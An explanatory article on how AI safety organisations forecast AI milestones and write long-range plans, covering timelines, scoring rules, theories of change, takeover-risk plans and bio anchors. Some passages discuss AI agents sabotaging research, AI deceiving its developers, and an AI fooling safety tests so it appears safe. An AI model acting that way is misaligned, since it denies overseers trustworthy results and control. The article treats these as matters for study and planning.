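# Long-range strategy and milestone forecasting in AI safety organisations

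## What these organisations plan for and forecast

AI safety organisations try to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), whether from people misusing it or from systems acting against their operators' wishes. Nearly all of them plan around the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, though nobody knows when it will arrive. People in the field call their beliefs about that date their "timelines", and call timelines of a few years "short". To plan, an organisation needs to estimate how likely AI is to reach a given capability by a given year. It also needs to choose work that will still be worthwhile if that estimate turns out wrong.

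### Who does the planning

The field is small: *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put it at about 1,100 full-time-equivalent staff in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022, with 68 active organisations doing technical research and 45 doing policy, advocacy and similar work. These are one person's estimates, and commenters objected that they leave out academics and Chinese institutes that do safety work without calling it AI safety. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* sorts about 115 organisations into seven types of actor. Where the money comes from and who controls the timetable matter most for planning, and four groups stand out on that basis.

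Research nonprofits rely largely on grants from philanthropic funders. Examples are METR, which measures what AI systems can do, and Redwood Research, which studies how to get safe work out of AI systems that may be untrustworthy. Their plans can easily extend beyond their funding. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for work on AI and forecasting, for example, offered six months to two years of funding. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* lists eleven funders and estimates that by far the largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), will give about $1 billion in 2026. Funders have to forecast the supply of money as well as AI. According to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, EA Funds is replacing its Long-Term Future Fund partly on a bet that a great deal of philanthropic money will arrive soon.

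Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI build the systems whose arrival other organisations try to forecast. Their safety teams are therefore closest to that development, but the companies can overrule them. Public programmes include the UK's AI Security Institute, the European AI Office, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and ARIA, a British research funding agency. Elections and budget rounds shape these programmes' schedules, and neither is timed to AI progress.

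Much of the work in all four groups is slow. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord writes that founding a research field, building an organisation, finishing a doctorate and rising through a government can be very valuable but take years. He would want many such plans to pay off before transformative AI arrives, since its arrival is likely to disrupt unfinished work. He gives the example of a book, which he estimates needs about five years to go from first plan to real influence. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would have had with no deadline. If the chance were 60%, it would keep 40%. Ord grants that quick work has another advantage, because fewer people work on AI safety now than will later, so direct work now counts for more.

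### Forecast, target, capability trigger, strategy

Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos note that businesses often confuse forecasts with goals and plans, in section 1.2 of their OTexts forecasting textbook, *Forecasting, planning and goals*. A forecast is an attempt to predict the future as accurately as possible. A goal is what one would like to happen, and a plan is the actions meant to make the forecast match the goal. AI safety organisations need a fourth category, because some of their commitments depend on what AI can do rather than on dates.

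Tidewater, an invented nonprofit, builds tests to catch AI agents that quietly sabotage the research people give them. It watches for one milestone, a defined event that outsiders can verify. The milestone is reached when an AI agent completes, without help, a safety-research project that would take a skilled researcher a year, and three outside reviewers find the result sound.

In January 2027, Tidewater's staff estimated a 20% chance that the milestone would arrive by the end of that year and a 50% chance by the end of 2029. These figures are a forecast, not a preference or a commitment, and the staff might much prefer that the milestone arrive in 2050.

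They also announce a target, which is a result they will try to achieve by a set date. Theirs is to have a test by December 2027 that catches at least nine in ten planted acts of sabotage. (Anthropic's published roadmap of dated safety goals is a real example on a larger scale.) A target can have a forecast attached, and Tidewater's staff give themselves a 60% chance of meeting this one. Aiming for something with a 60% chance of success is honest, but a funder who mistakes the target for a forecast will assume the chance is much closer to 100%.

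Tidewater uses AI agents to grade its own tests, which its staff think is tolerable only while the agents are fairly weak. So they have committed to stop using them for grading within 30 days of AI reaching the milestone, and not to resume until people have rechecked the grades. The milestone is a capability trigger, meaning a capability level at which the organisation must act, whether AI reaches it in 2027 or 2045. An organisation can set a trigger without an accurate forecast, but it has to notice when AI reaches the level, which takes a while when three reviewers must check a year's worth of research.

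An organisation's strategy consists of its long-range goal, the assumptions behind it and the steps meant to reach it. Tidewater's goal is for outsiders to be able to check AI agents for sabotage before companies hand most safety research to those agents. Its staff assume that sabotage leaves traces, that companies will let outsiders test unreleased models, and that the handover will not happen until a sabotage test works and companies have had eighteen months to adopt it. The steps are to build the test, try it at one company, and then persuade the others to use it.

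News affects the forecast, trigger, target and strategy differently. Suppose that in mid-2027 new evidence moves the staff's 50% date from the end of 2029 to the middle of 2028. This changes the forecast but not the trigger. The target is still December 2027, though the staff may decide to hire people and bring it forward. The strategy is now much less likely to work, because a test finished in December 2027 would take eighteen months to be adopted, until mid-2029, a year after the new 50% date. Even without such news, the strategy could fail if Tidewater hit its target but no company wanted the test.

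Real forecasts are often vaguer than Tidewater's. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would "most likely" arrive in 2026 or 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but has to work out what "powerful AI" means before the prediction can be tested.

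Forecasts can also mislead when their assumptions are unstated. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, clarified in August 2026 that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Its members had previously been inconsistent about this. An organisation that aims to slow AI development therefore cannot use those dates to predict what happens if it succeeds.

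### One date and the spread behind it

A forecast of when something will happen is a probability distribution over possible dates. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that the event will have happened. The mode is the most likely date. An 80% interval leaves a 10% chance that the event comes earlier and a 10% chance that it comes later or never. AI forecasts tend to peak fairly soon and have a long tail of later years, which makes the median later than the mode.

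Forethought's essay discusses an early 2026 forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo put only 27% on arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. The forecast gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that, so an organisation that prepared only for the most likely term would have had about a one-in-three chance of preparing for the right one.

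In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project complained that the Guardian, the Washington Post and others had compared its old mode with newer figures based on medians. It conceded that it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

Two organisations can agree on a median and still need quite different plans. These invented figures give the chance, as two organisations see it in January 2027, that transformative AI will have arrived by the end of each year:

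| | 2028 | 2030 | 2032 | 2036 | 2046 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow distribution | 2% | 15% | 50% | 95% | 99% |
| Broad distribution | 25% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 75% |

Two organisations may both forecast 2032, one with a narrow distribution around that year and the other with a broad one. A training programme whose students will be ready to contribute at the end of 2036 has a 5% chance of being in time under the narrow distribution and 40% under the broad one. An emergency plan for 2028 has a 2% chance of being needed under the narrow distribution and 25% under the broad one. The organisation with the narrow distribution can drop both and put nearly all its resources into work that matures around 2030, while the other has good reason to keep some of each. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives examples of work whose value depends on timelines. Investing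 in today's leading AI companies is most valuable if timelines are short, because a crash or a rival could later displace them, while outreach to high-school students is most valuable if timelines are long.

Ord thinks nearly everyone should hold a broad distribution. His own has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. He argues that because well-informed people disagree so much, anyone with a narrow range must be giving very little weight to the chance that their peers see things more clearly. He also warns officials against using the uncertainty to pick whichever credible date suits them or to justify waiting until things are clearer, which will probably not happen until the event is upon them.

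Since then one prominent group has moved its forecasts much earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published in November with Kokotajlo as a co-author, forecasts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The update gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, again assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Anyone who accepts those figures still has to plan for more than one date, because they leave at least a 35% chance that this happens in 2028 or later. But they make the case for slow work much weaker. If that AI would make Ord's five-year book too late, the book keeps at most 35% to 65% of its expected value, before counting the risk from 2028 onwards.

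The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports much longer timelines. It surveyed AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", people with strong forecasting records. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

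These dates assume that AGI will be developed at some point, which the experts gave an 80% chance. Multiplying by that 80% gives chances of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, though this is rough because it combines medians from two separate questions. The year by which these experts think AGI as likely as not therefore falls somewhere between 2050 and 2065, rather than in 2050.

Definitions explain only part of the gap between the two forecasts. The panel's definition adds a cost limit and a majority vote, but the AI Futures Project's requires AI better than top experts, which is a higher standard. The two groups also had different evidence. The panel answered in April and May 2026, months before METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. That estimate was the biggest reason for the November revision.

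### Calibration and the Brier score

Organisations that plan using forecasts will want to know how accurate their forecasters are. One test is calibration, which measures how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. For example, about 70% of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 70% occur. A forecaster can be well calibrated without much insight by giving every event the average rate. Coefficient Giving therefore defines accuracy by "proper" scoring rules, which reward both calibration and giving high probabilities to the events that occur.

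The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is such a rule. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

In January 2028 Tidewater's staff can score three forecasts from a year earlier:

| Event by the end of 2027 | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
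|---|---|---|---|
| A company lets Tidewater test an unreleased model | 0.9 | 1 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| The year-long-project milestone arrives | 0.2 | 0 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |
| Tidewater hits its target for the sabotage test | 0.6 | 0 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.41, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.137. Nearly all of the penalty comes from the staff's confidence in their own target. A rival who had given each event a 1 in 3 chance would have looked perfectly calibrated, since one of the three happened, but would have scored worse, at 0.222. The rival's forecasts would have lacked resolution, the ability to separate events that happen from events that do not.

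A scoring rule is "proper" if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 70% and reports 70% has an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better. Reporting 100% would raise the expected score to 0.30, and reporting 50% would raise it to 0.25.

Three forecasts are far too few to judge anyone's calibration. The score also barely distinguishes one small probability from another, which matters in a field concerned with catastrophes. If a disaster does not happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.0001 and one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.000001, which is almost the same score even though the first estimated ten times the risk.

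A forecast of transformative AI can also be checked only once, perhaps decades from now, so forecasters ask about nearer milestones. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to predict METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. This is the longest software task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete with 80% success. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, and METR reported 3.1 hours for one model before the survey closed. Such questions give quick feedback, but skill at answering them may not carry over to forecasts decades ahead.

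### From assumptions to revision

In a working organisation, all of this forms a loop. Tidewater's staff combine their assumptions with evidence about AI progress to make a forecast, then choose a plan whose steps should finish before the dates they now think likely. The budget covers salaries and computing time, with more engineers at once if the test has to work by December 2027, or a smaller team for longer if it can wait until 2030. At the end of the year they check events against what they wrote down. The hard part is deciding what to revise. If the sabotage test missed its target because the engineers needed six more months, they move the date. If it missed because sabotage often leaves no traces, an assumption has failed and they need to rethink the strategy. That is a much bigger change, like the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's turn from technical research to advocacy. Forecasts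 can change faster than anything else in the loop. In August 2026, even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based distributions gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would speed up progress as much as METR's estimate implied. By 10 November, Lifland and colleagues reported, the group had new dates. A nonprofit with staff under contract and a two-year grant cannot redo its budget that quickly.

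## How a long-range safety plan is written

Tidewater's sabotage test will help only if a company runs it, it catches real sabotage as well as the planted kind, and someone with authority holds back an AI agent that fails. An organisation that writes out such a chain, from its own activities to the effect it wants, has a theory of change. If Tidewater's staff give each of four steps in the chain a 70% chance of succeeding, assuming the earlier ones succeeded, the whole plan has a chance of 0.7⁴, or about 24%, so they would expect it to fail even though they are fairly confident of each step.

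### Working backward

Planners can find the links by working backwards. They describe the state they want, ask what would have to be true shortly before it, and repeat the question until they reach something they could begin now.

The same exercise also produces deadlines. Tidewater's staff forecast a 50% chance that AI will reach the year-long-project milestone by the end of 2029. Allowing eighteen months for adoption, Tidewater needs a working test by mid-2028, so its December 2027 target leaves six months to spare. But the staff also forecast a 20% chance that AI will reach the milestone by the end of 2027. To be ready for that, they would have needed a finished test in mid-2026, before they made the forecast. Tidewater therefore needs a different plan for the early case, such as persuading one company to keep having people check its agents' work by hand.

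*The Checklist* (September 2024), by Anthropic safety researcher Sam Bowman, lists what Anthropic or a similar company would have to get done for superhuman AI to go well. Bowman assumed that broadly human-level AI is possible, that it will probably arrive this decade in a world of business and politics much like today's, and that careless use of it could be extraordinarily destructive. The plan has three chapters. By the last, AI is broadly superhuman, governments are heavily involved, and the company has already made its most important decisions. The company must therefore solve the core of alignment (getting AI to pursue what people intend) before the second chapter ends, while AI systems are good enough to do much of the research. In the first chapter, the company prepares by improving security, developing tests for dangerous abilities, and building safeguards that hold even if an AI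 is trying to cause harm.

A detailed reply criticised the end state of Bowman's plan and the order of its steps. The end state seemed to amount to solving alignment and then handing over to the government, which is too little detail to judge whether the earlier steps lead somewhere acceptable. The reply also argued that a company needs security against the best-resourced states once AI makes its researchers more than five times as productive, which could happen before the stage at which Bowman had scheduled that security. It proposed instead to stop at AI roughly as capable as top human experts, make that AI trustworthy enough to take over the work, and have more than three years before anyone needs to build something much smarter.

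Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, worked backward from a much nearer date in *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025). He supposes that AI able to replace leading researchers could arrive around 2027, and that there will be no research breakthrough to help. At a minimum, his plan requires that nobody steals the AI and that the first AI to greatly speed up safety research is not secretly working against the people using it. The first priorities are therefore keeping AI systems' written reasoning readable, monitoring what they do, limiting the damage they could cause, learning how deception arises, testing, and security. Longer-term research into how models work internally comes second, though a planner with ten more years might well reverse that order.

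Google DeepMind's 2025 technical safety plan states its five assumptions unusually clearly. Each affects which measures the company looks for.

| Assumption | Consequence for the plan |
|---|---|
| AI keeps improving through today's methods | Develop safeguards that fit how companies already train AI |
| Progress will not stop at human level | Find ways to supervise AI whose work people cannot fully judge, with AI helping |
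| The timing is uncertain, but very capable AI by 2030 is plausible | Prefer safeguards that the company could put in place quickly |
| AI may speed up AI research, including research on its own successors | Expect little time to react, and use AI for safety research too |
| Abilities grow without large jumps for a given increase in computing power and research effort | Test safeguards on current systems and fix the flaws before stronger ones arrive |

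The last two assumptions are in tension. Progress might be smooth relative to research effort, but if AI multiplies that effort, a company could make several years' worth of progress in a few months. The plan also lists four kinds of risk but concentrates on two: people misusing AI, and AI acting against its developers' intentions. It largely leaves aside honest mistakes and harms from interactions among many companies, governments and AI systems.

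### The 2024 plan and what became of it

All these plans are too recent, or too tied to one company, to show how a plan for the field fares. A better case is the one that *Have we already lost?* (2026), a three-part retrospective from April, sets out as its author had understood it in mid-2024. It had three steps:

1. Buy time, mainly by getting AI companies to commit voluntarily to stop if their models proved dangerous.
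2. Build AI that could make researchers two or three times as productive, and make it safe enough to use. The safety methods did not have to work on much stronger AI.
3. Use that AI's labour, during the time bought, to find the technical and policy solutions needed for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best people at everything.

The steps rested on four assumptions. Nobody could halt AI development soon, but there might be enough political will for conditional commitments. People had neither the time nor the ability to solve alignment without AI's help. Fairly weak AI could supply a lot of useful labour. Researchers could describe the remaining problems precisely enough to set AI to work on them, even if it was only good at tasks with easily checked answers.

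The author thinks the community largely did what the plan called for. People went to work at Anthropic, built tests for dangerous abilities, developed safeguards for existing models and explored difficult research that AI might one day finish. So the outcome is a fairer test of the plan's assumptions than if nobody had followed it.

The first assumption held up worst. *Have we already lost?* says that by April 2026 its author no longer expected voluntary commitments by individual companies to hold. Most companies had made weaker commitments than Anthropic, which had since relaxed its own. The US government had become openly hostile to AI safety, and AI was advancing so quickly that the author could not rule out nearly full automation of coding by 2028. The plan had therefore bought less time than hoped, and less time had been available to begin with. Some political conditions were better.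 American voters were very sceptical of AI, though mostly because of concerns about jobs and electricity, and most of the government safety institutes and company safety teams had survived.

Several ambitious research programmes had tried to solve large parts of alignment rigorously, and none had achieved major success. This was consistent with the second assumption, that people need AI's help, but it was also discouraging because it meant AI would have fewer promising lines of research to continue.

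The third did best. The final part of *Have we already lost?* reports that improvised safety methods had kept working on more capable models than some people expected. As of April, models were bad at acting covertly without much prompting, and their written reasoning was still useful for monitoring them. One commenter doubted that this justified much optimism, since forecasters who expect AI to become deceptive expect it only at higher levels of ability. The commenter seems right. Good behaviour from weaker models supports using them for research, which is all that step two required, but it is little evidence of how their successors will behave.

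None of the three parts contains a verdict on the fourth assumption or the third step. The author had already noted that step three got the least effort, because many people hoped to improvise all the way. This neglect may be the plan's most serious fault, because the first two steps only supply time and labour, and hardly anyone had worked out how to use them.

The plan's fallback was for a careful company to get far enough ahead to slow down for several months without losing its lead. In 2024 the author considered this a distant second choice, but two years later it looked more plausible because Anthropic's models had caught up with OpenAI's. The drawback was that the author estimated Anthropic now employed most of the field's talent, weighted by skill, so its errors of judgement could become the whole field's. One commenter called this estimate an exaggeration, and another thought it plausible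 for technical work but false for policy and forecasting.

The author still answers no to the title's question, and wrote all three posts very quickly. A commenter on the first post also thought this had been the plan of the people around Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and that other groups had been working to keep different plans possible.

### A plan for each political climate

The 2024 plan depended on a guess about politics. Planners can instead write several plans, one for each level of political support. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, did this for the risk of AI systems taking control from people. Plan A needs the most political will. In Plan D, only a small team inside a company cares about the risk, and it has little computing power. Plan E applies where almost nobody is trying, so the first job is to build political will. Greenblatt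 put the risk of takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

In July 2026 Greenblatt and five co-authors developed this into a year-by-year scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. They recommend its Plan A as the least bad plan they know of, but do not predict that it will happen. In the scenario, action by the US and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) lays out the steps of a plan in order. In 2029 the United States proposes a deal and China accepts. Owners of large data centres declare their chips, each country inspects the other's, and all new training stops. Research restarts in 2030 under four principles: slow down whenever safety requires it, publish nearly all AI research, spread the technology across many companies and countries, and keep progress reversible. Reversibility means relying more on bigger data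 centres than on better algorithms, because a government can switch off a data centre but nobody can recall a leaked algorithm. AI then improves until 2035, when it matches top human experts in every field, and developers stop making it more capable while they work out how to trust it. In 2040 regulators begin to allow a careful move to superintelligence.

The authors told the plan as a story to test it. They think most AI policy proposals turn out not to work when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible scenario in which they succeed. Working backward from the goal shows which conditions a plan needs, and telling the story forward shows whether anyone would have a reason to create them.

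The authors also describe the alternatives. Eli Lifland estimated how each would go if someone attempted it from early 2029, and five of the authors estimated how likely each was to happen:

| Plan | Who slows AI down | Years from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China, by verified agreement | about 6 | 72% | 3–15% |
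| B | The US, after sabotaging China's programme | about 2–3 | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+ | The US, through domestic regulation | about 1.5 | 45% | 8–25% |
| C | The leading company, by using up some of its lead | about 1.1 | 40% | 10–20% |
| D | Nobody | about 1 | 25% | 25–50% |

Lifland has little confidence in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B, C or D. The table omits Plan S, an indefinite halt. The authors think Plan S might be even better than Plan A, but they expect it to collapse within a decade or so, with less safety research done in the meantime.

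Figures like these can help an organisation choose what to work on. On Lifland's numbers, making Plan A ten percentage points more likely at Plan D's expense would raise the overall chance of avoiding takeover by 4.7 points. Doing the same for Plan C would raise it by 1.5, so campaigning for Plan C would have to be about three times as effective to have the same benefit. According to Hamamoto, Greenblatt puts the chance of avoiding takeover at about 80% under Plan C and 55% under Plan D, and no author puts it above 81% under Plan A. It is doubtful that these figures are comparable, because they come from different parts of *AI 2040* with different definitions. If they are, Greenblatt considers a careful company nearly as safe as an international treaty, which would fit the advice in Greenblatt's 2025 article to concentrate on Plans C and D and on the people inside AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo's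 figures are about 30% under Plan C and at least 70% under Plan A, so the treaty has a much larger benefit on those estimates. Two people can therefore agree on the list of plans and still disagree about what to fund. The estimates are also unstable. Greenblatt gave a risk of 7% for an earlier version of Plan A, while the lowest risk any author now gives for it is 19%.

Plan A's assumptions are demanding. A reader replying to the AI Futures Project pointed out that the plan needs political leaders to accept the safety community's view of AI and China by 2028, although most politicians treat the two as separate issues. Another critic argued that researchers might find an algorithm so efficient that dangerous AI runs on modest hardware, which would make inspecting data centres useless. Others replied that Plan A includes serious efforts to slow work on algorithms.

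The deal also has to last more than ten years. Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan and introduced it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), considers collapse its biggest risk and offers the plan as a minimum standard for judging politicians' proposals. *Plan A by AI 2040* adds that collapse could leave the world worse off than if nobody had signed, because there would be far more computing power by then and a new race to superintelligence would be faster and more dangerous. This objection is hard to answer, since the plan builds up that computing power on purpose. The plan's remedy is to make the data centres easy to destroy if the agreement fails.

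The scenario puts an international agreement first. In August, within a month of publication, the team wrote that it might be better to start with regulation inside the United States and expand that into an international agreement.

### Deciding in advance what would change the plan

*AI 2040* comes with a separate, more technical alignment roadmap by Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen. According to a reply in the discussion of *AI 2040*, the roadmap is written from the perspective of Plan C, which has much less lead time than Plan A. Governments provide the lead time in Plan A, whereas the roadmap assumes only a responsible company that is one to twelve months ahead of its rivals. The company's leaders would accept a costly delay of several months but are still inclined to press on. Greenblatt and Larsen think an AI takeover is arguably the most likely result even if the company follows their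 advice.

The roadmap's phases depend on what AI can do. The company prepares until AI more than triples the productivity of the people who develop it. It then puts as much AI labour as it can into safety, under strict safeguards. It stops making AI more capable when its systems could, if trustworthy, take over both AI development and safety research. It uses most of its lead to make them trustworthy and then hands the work over to them.

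Greenblatt expects AI to speed up safety research less than AI development, because the results of safety research are harder to check. In one estimate, he calculates the speed-up in safety research by raising the speed-up in AI development to the power of 0.6. If AI makes development 3 times as fast, safety research becomes about 1.9 times as fast (3^0.6). If development becomes 15 times as fast, safety research becomes about 5 times as fast. The plan needs a pause because safety research falls further behind even though it speeds up a great deal.

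The roadmap is unusually specific about which observations should change it:

- If the company has a large lead, it can pause earlier, since it will still have time to finish the safety work.
- If rivals advance mainly by stealing its models, slowing down costs little, and the company might simply keep pace with them.
- If it finds a way to keep even stronger AI honest but has not finished preparing the handover, it may continue past the planned pause to get better help.
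- If it catches its AI systems deliberately deceiving it, it should reconsider how it is using them, inform the public and use the evidence to argue for Plan A.
- If its main ways of testing for safety turn out not to work, it should switch to methods that it has good theoretical reasons to trust.

Greenblatt and Larsen acknowledge a gap in the last item. The company can respond to a failed test only if it knows the test has failed. If an AI fools the test, the company sees the same result it would see from a safe AI and carries on.

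### One plan for the field, or many

Even a perfect sabotage test would not make AI safe unless companies used it and acted on the results. Most projects in the field depend on other people's work in this way, so some people want a single public plan that everyone can see and amend. They argue that such a plan would help funders spot the parts nobody is working on and help newcomers tell which work matters. They think even a bad plan would be useful, because its flaws would show where the field needs more people. The neglected third step of the 2024 plan is a good example of such a gap.

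There are several objections to a shared plan. People disagree about how hard alignment is and how long a treaty would last, so they may never agree on a plan, or may agree only on one too vague to guide anybody. If they did unite behind one, a single mistake could ruin the whole effort. A detailed public plan for enforcing rules would also help people evade them. *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* recommends alignment research, standards and monitoring, careful AI companies, and information security, and suggests that working on these is about as much of a plan as the field needs for now. *AI Preparedness*, by the think tank CFG, makes a related case to European governments. It considers five paths that AI might take, from stagnation to AI that improves itself, and warns against betting heavily on any of them.

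*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* proposes a broad set of overlapping plans, so that at least one works even if many of the assumptions behind the others turn out false. This helps less when the plans depend on the same conditions. If three independent plans each have a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If all three instead need a cooperative US government, which has a 50% chance of happening, and each would then independently have a 60% chance of success, each plan still has a 30% chance overall. But the chance that at least one works falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³), or about 47%. Dozens of organisations with separate plans can therefore provide much less protection than they appear to if those plans share conditions.

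The field may gain more from a shared list of assumptions than from a shared plan. Organisations could still pursue different plans, and funders could check whether too many of them rely on the same company or the same election. The closest thing to such a list may be a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, which *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* describes as the broadest plan published. The report describes four possible futures and what each would need to end well. Barnett and Scher prefer the one in which governments build the ability to switch off dangerous AI and then halt its development. This future appears to depend on the fewest conditions, but persuading governments to halt AI could be harder than meeting all the conditions of another plan.

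## How forecasts of AI milestones are built

Tidewater's staff need a date for their milestone, but they cannot directly measure how close AI is to completing a year-long research project. Forecasters usually choose something they can measure instead, such as the computing power used to train an AI system. They project its growth and decide what level would mean the milestone had been reached. Since they are unsure about both the growth rate and the level, they run the calculation many times with different values to produce a spread of dates. They then adjust the spread for anything they think the calculation leaves out.

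### Biological anchors

In 2020 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked its senior researcher Ajeya Cotra to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* noted that the foundation probably held most of the field's money, so her answer was likely to affect millions of dollars in grants.

Cotra's indicator was the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. Operations are easy to count, and AI systems had improved fairly predictably as developers used more operations to train them. She then asked how many operations it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford that many.

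Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. The question has no single answer. She made six guesses, called anchors, and gave each a weight, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains:

| Anchor | What it assumes | Operations (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as one brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
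| Neural network, short | A brain-sized system that learns from stretches of work lasting seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | A system with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium | The brain-sized system, learning from stretches of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long | The same, with stretches of days to decades | 10³⁷ | 20% |
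| Evolution | All the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six estimates are far too low. Cotra considered her largest source of uncertainty to be how long a system must work before anyone can tell whether it did well. A system that must work for a month before getting feedback needs far more training than one that gets feedback every minute.

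To estimate when training would become affordable, Cotra extended three trends. Better algorithms would halve the operations needed every two to three years, the price of an operation would halve every two and a half years, and spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. The combined estimate was about an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, a founder of Open Philanthropy, called this the best available method, though he saw it as a way to bound the date rather than pinpoint it.

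By 2026, a date in the 2050s looked much too late to most forecasters in the field. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error to the estimated rate at which algorithms improve. Cotra had expected their efficiency to rise by about 30% a year, but it roughly tripled each year. Her main evidence was a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not work on it directly. She said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

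Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) grew 10.7-fold a year rather than 3.6-fold. Training GPT-3, the most advanced AI in 2020, took about 10²³ operations. Getting from there to the medium neural network anchor takes about 21 years at a constant 3.6-fold a year and 11 years at 10.7-fold. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which allowed for AI speeding up AI research, gave a median of 2043. Recalculating it with the measured growth rates gives 2030.

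The strange anchors that drew so much criticism had little effect on the forecast, because the high and low guesses cancel out. Keeping only the anchor based on a human brain that plans over hours to days gives almost the same result. Marius Hobbhahn made the better criticism that Cotra had used single values for algorithmic progress and prices instead of ranges. This made the model overconfident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now expect.

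Cotra had moved her own median to about 2040 by 2022, mainly because she had lowered the level of capability that the milestone required. She had pictured AI that could do nearly all scientific work, but came to think that AI able to automate most AI research would soon lead to the rest. She also found that she had underestimated, by a factor of almost ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. In January 2026 she gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within the year.

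### Measuring what AI can do

Computing power is an input, and forecasters who rely on it have to guess what capabilities it will produce. METR's time horizon is a more direct indicator of those capabilities. METR measures or estimates how long each of its software tasks would take a human expert, then reports the task length at which AI succeeds half the time (the 50% horizon) and 80% of the time (the 80% horizon). The 50% horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025, which makes it easy to extrapolate.

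In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon that would be measured by the end of the year. The longest so far was about five hours, and continuing the trend would have given a little under 20 hours by year's end. She raised her median to 24 hours in case progress had sped up. Weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra then raised her guess for the year's end to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026).

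The measurement had become very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only 19 tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. It is hard to distinguish between systems that pass most of a test. Cotra doubted that her colleagues could write enough new long tasks to keep measuring through the year.

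Forecasters also have to decide how long a horizon the milestone requires. Two of the people who built the timelines model for *AI 2027* chose different thresholds for a "superhuman coder", an AI that does everything the best engineers do, but much faster and more cheaply. Eli Lifland chose ten years of human work and Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half. The thresholds differ by a factor of about 80, or more than six doublings, which would take nearly four years at seven months per doubling.

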